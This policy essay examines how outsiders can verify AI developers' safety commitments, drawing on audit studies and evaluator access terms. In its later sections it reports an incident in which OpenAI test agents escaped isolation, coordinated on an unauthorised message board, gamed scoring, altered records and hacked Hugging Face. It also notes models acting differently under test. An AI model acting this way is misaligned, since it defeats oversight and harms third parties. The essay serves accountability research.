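*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes legal and technical safe harbours as a remedy. The legal one would commit companies not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws responsibly. The technical one would protect those people's accounts from closure, for example by letting universities or another independent body vouch for them. Both would protect testers without reducing the developer's liability for injuries, unlike the safe harbour in the first version of California's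 SB 813.

Wang and colleagues link the low scores for rewarding outside reports to these fears. A reward does little to encourage a researcher who thinks claiming it might lead to a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours, but only for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice. That seems sensible, since someone extracting instructions for a weapon could otherwise claim to be doing research. But a safe harbour would only make it safer for researchers to test what they can already reach, without entitling them to the weights, the training data or a company's test results.

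#### The Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives European researchers a stronger right to study online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Eligible researchers can ask a company for data already public on its service, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025 they have also been able to apply for internal data through a national regulator. The regulator checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. If it approves the request, the company must comply, although it can propose an alternative when disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

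Experience with the public data suggests that such a right needs vigorous enforcement. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million over misleading account verification, its archive of advertisements and its obstruction of researchers. The Commission found that X's terms forbade eligible researchers from independently collecting data that any user could see, and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023, so researchers waited almost two years for a decision.

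Legislators writing AI laws could still learn from Article 40. X broke the law when it obstructed researchers, whereas an AI developer that closes a researcher's account usually breaks no law. The system for internal data also shows how a regulator can screen researchers without letting the company choose them. But Article 40 is meant for studying risks to society, and researchers need to know roughly what data to ask for, so they wouldn't think to request a test's results if nobody outside the developer knew the test had been skipped.

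### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows that outsiders can detect a serious breach without inside access. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. The two Volkswagens among them had met the limits in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted up to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the American standard allowed.

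The measurements, published in May 2014, showed a problem but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that was supposed to fix them. Californian officials tested the updated cars in 2015 and still found excessive emissions. They and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised when a car was undergoing a laboratory test and reduced emissions only then.

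The regulators got that admission without searching Volkswagen's offices, because they could keep the new cars off the market. A regulator that licensed AI models would have similar leverage. But a criminal investigation later had to establish who had known about the fraud. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to charges that included obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents, and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine.

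It would be harder to catch an AI developer this way. The researchers could obtain the same cars that customers drove, the law set a numerical limit, and an instrument could measure the exhaust. Outsiders can pay to use a released AI model, but not one that a company keeps for itself. The limits in safety frameworks are often vague, and no instrument reliably measures how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. AI models also sometimes recognise tests and behave differently in them, even when nobody at the company intended this, so an outside tester could repeat the regulators' mistake of trusting the laboratory result.

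If a commitment covers the measurable behaviour of a released product, though, outsiders may need only the product and a good test to detect a breach. They needed only the company's published score to check xAI's limit on dishonesty.

### Measuring what outsiders miss

Counting known breaches doesn't show what share of all breaches outsiders catch, because the count leaves out any that nobody noticed. Estimating that share would require checking the same commitments with and without inside access, and no one appears to have published such a comparison for AI developers.

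To test whether outsiders can detect broken commitments, researchers could choose, say, 200 commitments from several companies, without knowing whether the companies had kept them. One group, using only public documents and released models, would record whether the company had kept each commitment, broken it, or left too little evidence to tell. Two teams of auditors would then independently check all 200, with access to staff, records and internal models.

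Suppose that the first audit team found 30 breaches and the second found 24, of which 18 appeared on both lists. The second team would have caught 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it was equally likely to catch any breach, its 24 would be about 60% of the total, so the estimated total would be

24 ÷ 0.6 = 40 breaches.

The two audit teams together would have found 36 of an estimated 40 breaches, leaving about four that both missed. If the group without access had found ten, it would have caught 25%, compared with 75% for the first audit team and 60% for the second. The comparison should also count false accusations, because a group that accused every company of breaking every commitment would catch every breach.

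The estimate of 40 would probably be too low, since both teams would probably miss a well-hidden breach. Companies might also behave better if they knew the study was coming, so the auditors should examine conduct from before its announcement. If companies could refuse to take part, those with the most to hide probably would. From 2028, Illinois's compulsory audits could supply part of the evidence, if researchers recorded their own judgements before the auditors reported.

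If outsiders caught most of what the auditors found, legislators would do better to focus on larger penalties and clearer promises. If outsiders caught only a quarter, as in the example, and missed breaches involving untested or dangerous models, the practical case for compulsory access would be strong.

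## Do audits and inspections produce truthful reports and safer conduct?

Access to a developer's records achieves little if the auditor has a reason to misreport them. Most private auditors work for the company they audit, which can replace them if it dislikes the report. Researchers have tested in other industries whether this makes auditors less honest, and whether audits and inspections change what companies do. Nobody appears to have run such a test on AI developers, whose closest arrangements with outside assessors date from autumn 2026.

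### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test different rules. They took 473 factories and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years:

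- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories soon after the auditor's visit (a "backcheck").
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing better auditors.

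The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution readings followed a bell curve, that would move a factory from the 50th percentile for pollution to about the 42nd. Most of this modest improvement came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity.

The researchers changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment gives only limited evidence of how much each change contributed. It also concerned chimney emissions, which engineers can measure. Still, it is unusually strong evidence that auditors whom companies choose and pay can mislead a regulator on a large scale, and that better rules can largely fix this.

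A much larger observational study from the United States found a similar problem. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers choose which private garage tests their car. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars. Those garages might have been in areas with better cars, though the researchers adjusted for many differences between vehicles. The pattern supports the California Senate committee's fear that competing AI certifiers would lower their standards.

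### Why inspections worked in California and hardly worked in Gujarat

Government inspectors do not depend on the companies they inspect for business, and their inspections can make workplaces safer, though they do not always change what companies do. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency had inspected at random between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. The inspected workplaces then had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury claim costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or drove companies out of business.

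The figures came from insurance claims, so an employer could have improved its record by discouraging injured workers from claiming. But minor injuries are the easiest to hide, and hiding them would have reduced the number of claims more than their total cost. Instead, the cost fell more than the number of claims, which suggests that workplaces did become safer. The 26% figure is uncertain because a few severe injuries can account for much of the total cost.

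*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo and colleagues, reports a more disappointing result from a second experiment in Gujarat. The regulator inspected a randomly chosen half of 960 factories about twice as often as the rest. Inspectors found more violations at the factories they inspected more often, but compliance rose only slightly and average pollution hardly changed.

Both studies used random visits, so their results must differ for other reasons, and penalties are probably one of them. Gujarat's regulator mostly reserved its severe penalties for extreme polluters, so many of the extra visits led only to a warning letter. California's inspectors could fine an employer for an ordinary hazard and order it to fix the problem. Employers also gain from preventing injuries, through lower insurance costs and fewer lost working days, whereas a factory that installs a filter pays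 for cleaner air that mostly benefits its neighbours. The Gujarat experiment also added visits to factories that inspectors already knew, while many Californian employers rarely saw an inspector.

Duflo and colleagues also think the regulator had a good idea of which factories polluted most. When inspectors could choose which factories to visit, they went to the ones they suspected of polluting most. Using a model of how factories and the regulator behave, the researchers estimated that these visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, since the experiment did not randomly vary how much freedom inspectors had to choose factories.

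An AI regulator would have trouble choosing targets as the Gujarat inspectors did. They had earlier pollution readings and could sometimes see the smoke, but a skipped safety test leaves no sign that a passer-by would notice. Random checks may therefore be more useful for AI than they were in Gujarat, at least until regulators learn which developers to suspect. The checks would also need to lead to penalties because an AI safety lapse, like pollution and unlike a workplace injury, mostly endangers people outside the company.

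Advance notice can also make an audit more effective. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reports an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A village normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken arranged for randomly chosen villages to learn before construction that an audit was certain. Engineers then took samples from the finished roads to estimate what the roads should have cost. The audits reduced the share of spending that the engineers could not account for by eight percentage points, from about 28%. But officials in the audited villages also gave more of the work to their relatives, which the auditors were less likely to object to. AI developers might similarly shift their effort towards whatever the auditor plans to check.

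### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. An employer that uses such software must post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants that it uses the software.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Wright and colleagues could not tell whether the employers without audit reports, more than 95% of the total, were breaking the law. Those employers may not have used the kind of software the law covers, or may have used it and decided that the law did not apply to them.

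The law gives employers a lot of room to decide whether it covers them. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules narrow this to cases where the software's score is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a person's conclusion. An employer can claim to be exempt by saying that a recruiter looks at the score and then makes up her own mind. It doesn't have to tell anyone that it considers itself exempt, so a missing report doesn't show whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

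The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. A December 2025 review by New York's state comptroller found that the city department responsible had relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. The low number is unsurprising, since applicants often cannot tell that software has scored them. When the comptroller's staff called the city's information line about hiring software, 75% of their calls did not reach the right place. The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

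Laws on frontier AI leave less doubt about who is covered, because they mostly use thresholds for computing power and revenue. A developer may still be able to decide when a duty applies. Google argued that its "Deep Think" update needed no new evaluation because it ran on an old model, which had much the same effect as an employer's argument that a recruiter makes the final decision. An AI law could require a company that claims an exemption to file its reasons with the regulator, so that there would be a document to check even without an audit.

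### What AI companies let their assessors see and publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" soon afterwards. Both companies then had to agree terms with evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. A Reuters report carried by CNA describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute publicly. Those in the highest tier also get access close to an employee's. METR is in the highest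 tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest. Anthropic also works with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI described the agreements as "deep access" and said they support its commitments under the White House accord. The table combines the companies' terms with those their assessors have described.

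| | Who selects | Who pays | What the assessor may see | Who may publish | What the developer may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (highest tier) | Anthropic | METR, under Anthropic's plan for non-profits | About what Anthropic's own risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | METR, without approval | Narrow categories agreed beforehand |
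| SecureBio at Anthropic (lowest tier) | Anthropic | Unclear | Material on chemical and biological weapons, for a review of one chapter of a risk report | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval | In effect anything, since Anthropic must approve the report |
| Faculty at Anthropic (tier unclear) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled when Anthropic announced the partnership | Anthropic reserves approval over reports by new evaluators | In effect anything, while Anthropic must approve reports |
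| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Model versions, test records and monitoring records from one large training run | METR | Confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
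| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, safety documents and approved researchers | Transluce, but not results about models used only internally | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire, though it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

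The developer chose the assessor in every case. Publication rights differed more and were disputed in October. In a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

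METR's publication terms have improved. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. Under METR's new agreement with Anthropic, Anthropic "cannot veto publication" (quoted in Spanish in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

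#### What METR has published so far

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. An assessor that only wanted to please the company would probably have left that out.

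The other report estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times as fast.

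METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says at the top that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

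That is a serious reason, because a competitor would certainly read the report. But withholding the evidence leaves readers roughly where Gujarat's regulator was before the experiment, with an auditor's conclusion and no way to repeat the measurement. They do at least know that evidence is missing, and METR has a reputation to lose. A second evaluator with the same access could check the conclusion without publishing the secrets.

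McCandlish also said that this work began before the embedded-evaluator programme and is separate from it, so the work is weak evidence of how Anthropic will handle redactions under the October terms.

#### Criticism of the two programmes

Some critics think METR's team at Anthropic is too small. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The comparison is also weak because bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

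Anthropic said in October that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays Faculty directly for its work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic's fee may matter little to a firm as large as Accenture, but the joint business gives Accenture another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

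OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism, mostly for falling short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, only two of the four seem able to talk to employees properly, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team.

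OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. Apollo cannot publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

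This rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it could also make an employee's warning hard to report. Employees may be cautious anyway, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sharing information.

The narrow scope matters even more for enforcement because, as thezvi observes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed, which included examining internal incidents. All four projects could make OpenAI's models safer without showing anyone outside the company whether it ran every test it promised. thezvi welcomes them as a voluntary first step.

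### What the evaluators asked for

In September a group of evaluators published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for their work: independent control over findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. They also wrote that an embedded evaluator should not have other significant business with the company it assesses. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. On 14 October METR added its own proposals, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

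METR's agreement with Anthropic meets much of this. Faculty's business ties seem to conflict with the letter, and Apollo's restricted conversations at OpenAI fall well short of private interviews. Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition for a voluntary arrangement to meet, because a company can retaliate by not inviting the evaluator back.

Evaluators feel this pressure. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

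METR has an incentive similar to that of the pollution auditors in Gujarat, who could lose next year's fee if they reported high readings. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment for its November assessment, and it could lose next year's access. The comparison is limited because a pollution auditor could hope that nobody would ever check his figures, whereas METR publishes its work and could be embarrassed if a reader later discovered that a report was false. METR's donors also support it largely because they trust its judgement.

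### Which of Gujarat's reforms are missing

Anthropic's arrangement with METR includes something like one of the four reforms, because METR funds its own work and its income does not depend on Anthropic's approval. Gujarat's experiment went further. It paid auditors from a fund that neither they nor the factories controlled, and the fee was high enough to cover proper measurements. A non-profit that raises its own money may stay independent, but it can check only as much as its donors will pay for. Faculty is paid by the company whose work it checks, as Gujarat's auditors were before the experiment.

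None of the seven arrangements assigns assessors at random, pays them more for accuracy, or uses backchecks, in which someone else repeats an assessor's work. OpenAI has four assessors but gave each a different subject, so their findings can hardly contradict one another. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports check the company's own account, but nobody repeats METR's work.

The experiment also relied on a regulator, already present in the old system, that received the reports and could close a factory. The accord sends reports to a committee of the company's own board. From 2028, Illinois's attorney general will be able to read the audits, but the developer will choose the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system.

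Legislators could adopt most of the missing reforms without much new science. Developers could pay a levy into a fund, and a public body could draw the assessor for each job from a list of qualified organisations with no conflict of interest. Backchecks are harder, because an engineer can measure soot again the next day, but there is no equivalent instrument for the risk that people lose control of an AI system, so two honest evaluators could examine the same model and disagree. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra calls the science of that risk "nascent" and warns that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when companies do not make claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute.

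Many commitments do not depend on that science, however. A second team can check whether a company ran a promised test before release, how many employees could access the model weights, and whether the published results match the internal ones. A trial of auditor independence could start with commitments like these.

Suppose 15 developers each had four assessments a year, 60 in total, and each assessment covered five such promises. A public body would randomly divide the assessments into two groups. Developers would choose the assessors in one group, and the public body would choose them by lot in the other. All assessors would receive the same fee from the same fund, so any difference between the groups would come from how assessors were selected, not how they were paid. The Gujarat experiment could not separate these two effects. Another team, with the same access but no knowledge of the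 assessors' conclusions, would then recheck a random sample of the promises that assessors had reported as kept.

The main result would be the share of those favourable findings that turned out to be false. If that share was 30% when developers chose the assessor and 10% when they did not, rechecking about 62 findings in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The sample would have to be larger in practice, because findings about the same company tend to resemble each other. To test the effect of payment as well, the body could randomly vary whether the fee came from the fund or directly from the developer.

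Testing whether audits make developers behave better requires a different comparison, closer to Olken's. The public body could pick half of each company's commitments at random, announce a year ahead that auditors would check them, and then check every commitment, including the unannounced ones. If companies kept 90% of the announced commitments and 70% of the others, the prospect of an audit would probably have made a difference. Some of the gap might come from companies neglecting the commitments they thought nobody would check, so the auditors would also need the previous year's records to see whether compliance had improved overall.

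## Can an incident be explained without the power to compel evidence?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by the end of August the victim, OpenAI and outside researchers had all published long reports on the attack. The researchers had no power to compel evidence and relied on what OpenAI agreed to show them. They explained much of what the agents had done but learned far less about what OpenAI's staff had done, which matters more for proving that the company broke a commitment.

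### How the two companies traced the attack

The attack grew out of a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent has to break into software through one particular flaw. OpenAI ran the test on tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards. The agents should have had no contact with each other or with the open internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

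Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, and it cut off the intruders on 13 July. Three days later, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had worked this out largely by using AI to analyse the intrusion, but it did not know whose agents they were.

OpenAI took longer, according to the timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). On 16 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July it found that its agents had attacked its internal systems, and it started revoking credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers.

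Hugging Face detected the attack but relied on OpenAI to identify who was responsible, and OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have found out, although it had already gone to the FBI, which can get records from internet companies and might eventually have traced the agents.

Hugging Face also had evidence only from its own servers. On 28 July it published a 23-page technical account, while OpenAI's update that week consisted of seven bullet points, according to Fortune (2026). As Willison (2026) pointed out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, readers still had to wait for OpenAI to explain how the agents had escaped.

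OpenAI's full report of 26 August included facts that embarrassed the company. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By then, OpenAI had also revised its public account. The blogger Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes don't mean public reporting failed, as long as the company dates and explains its corrections. That seems fair, though outsiders could rarely tell which statements still needed correcting.

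### The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI invited METR to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is 91 pages long. OpenAI's own report is 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

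METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI intended them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. It also limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the agents kept compromising OpenAI's systems after that.

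METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning and removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. METR wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in its report.

#### What the researchers found out

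About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

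The inquiry also changed the explanation of why the agents did it. In early accounts, they were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The test's developers estimated that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve through the permitted flaw, and agents with an impossible task looked for ways to fool the scoring program. They assumed that the program would check how they had got their answers. Many of them were attacking another company to get past a check that OpenAI had never set up.

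METR's explanation is useful for preventing a repeat. A developer that thought its agents were stealing answers might just guard the answers better, but the explanation suggests that it should also remove impossible tasks. METR also found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but that this rarely stopped them.

#### How the findings changed as more data arrived

OpenAI had originally planned for two days. The researchers began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and asked for more. OpenAI gave them about 200 others, plus a full copy of the message board late on the last day. The researchers wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

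On 3 August METR proposed a broader set of records, but OpenAI chose to use the existing ones because assembling the rest would take a long time. During the second visit, the researchers tested how much they were missing. They took a random sample of messages, found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written them. Only three appeared in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

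OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. These came from a simple search for agents that had used the message board, whereas OpenAI had picked the earlier transcripts by looking for signs of the intrusion. The final collection of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. The researchers could now follow the agents' joint projects from beginning to end. They also learned that agents had altered some of the records, apparently only on a small scale.

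If the inquiry had ended after two days, METR would have had less than a third of the relevant activity to work from. It got the rest by persuading OpenAI, which deserves credit for agreeing. But a company with more to hide could have ended the inquiry then and still had a respected evaluator's report to show the public.

More access would not have solved every problem. Three researchers could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, do most of the reading. METR caught it making mistakes and describing the agents too charitably, and could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading. A subpoena would have added more transcripts, but the researchers needed more people, more time, and perhaps a model from another company.

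#### What the inquiry could not answer

In July, METR had published a list of what a full investigation would require. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. The table compares that list with what METR got at OpenAI.

| What METR said investigators need | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
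| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts by the third visit, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |
| For deeper work, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

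OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it left METR unable to test its explanations. If the agents attacked because their tasks were impossible, for example, an investigator would want to give the same model tasks it could complete and see whether the attacks stopped.

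METR therefore explained why the agents tried to get into Hugging Face, but not how OpenAI came to train agents that would do it. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases, which might be part of the reason, but METR could not investigate this.

The inquiry also mostly excluded OpenAI's own conduct. California alleges in its lawsuit that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Testing that allegation would require finding out who at OpenAI saw which warning, when they saw it, and what they did about it. None of the seven questions covered this. This is not a criticism of METR, which studies AI models and never claimed to be investigating a breach. But while the inquiry is good evidence that volunteers can explain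 a model's behaviour, it provides hardly any that they can establish a company's fault.

### Do companies report their own incidents?

Axios notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three Anthropic models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents dating back to April. Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

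Anthropic published this without being forced to, which supports the case for voluntary reporting, though the timing somewhat weakens it. The incidents may have come to light because OpenAI's announcement prompted other companies to search their logs, or because admitting to a break-in was less embarrassing after a competitor had done it. Either way, the public might have learned of them much later if Hugging Face had been less able to detect intruders.

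SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had accessed a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. The portal concerned Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and the government received notice only after a delay. A statistics portal may contain nothing private, but the agency needed to be able to judge that for itself. Many organisations keep server logs for only a few weeks or months, so a late warning can leave the victim without logs to examine. Incident-reporting laws in Europe and the United States might not have helped, because they mostly require a company to tell a regulator, not a foreign victim.

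### The robotaxi crash that Cruise left half told

Regulators have already dealt with one company that gave an incomplete account of a serious accident involving AI. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

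Cruise met several regulators the next day but did not tell them about the dragging. Its first written reports to the federal road safety agency also left it out. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to investigate, interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It found that Cruise's staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection had sometimes kept officials from seeing it properly. The firm blamed bad leadership and mistakes of judgement, and found no proof that Cruise had set out to mislead anyone.

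California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned about the dragging from another agency and asked for the full video. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information. The federal agency later fined Cruise $1.5 million. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

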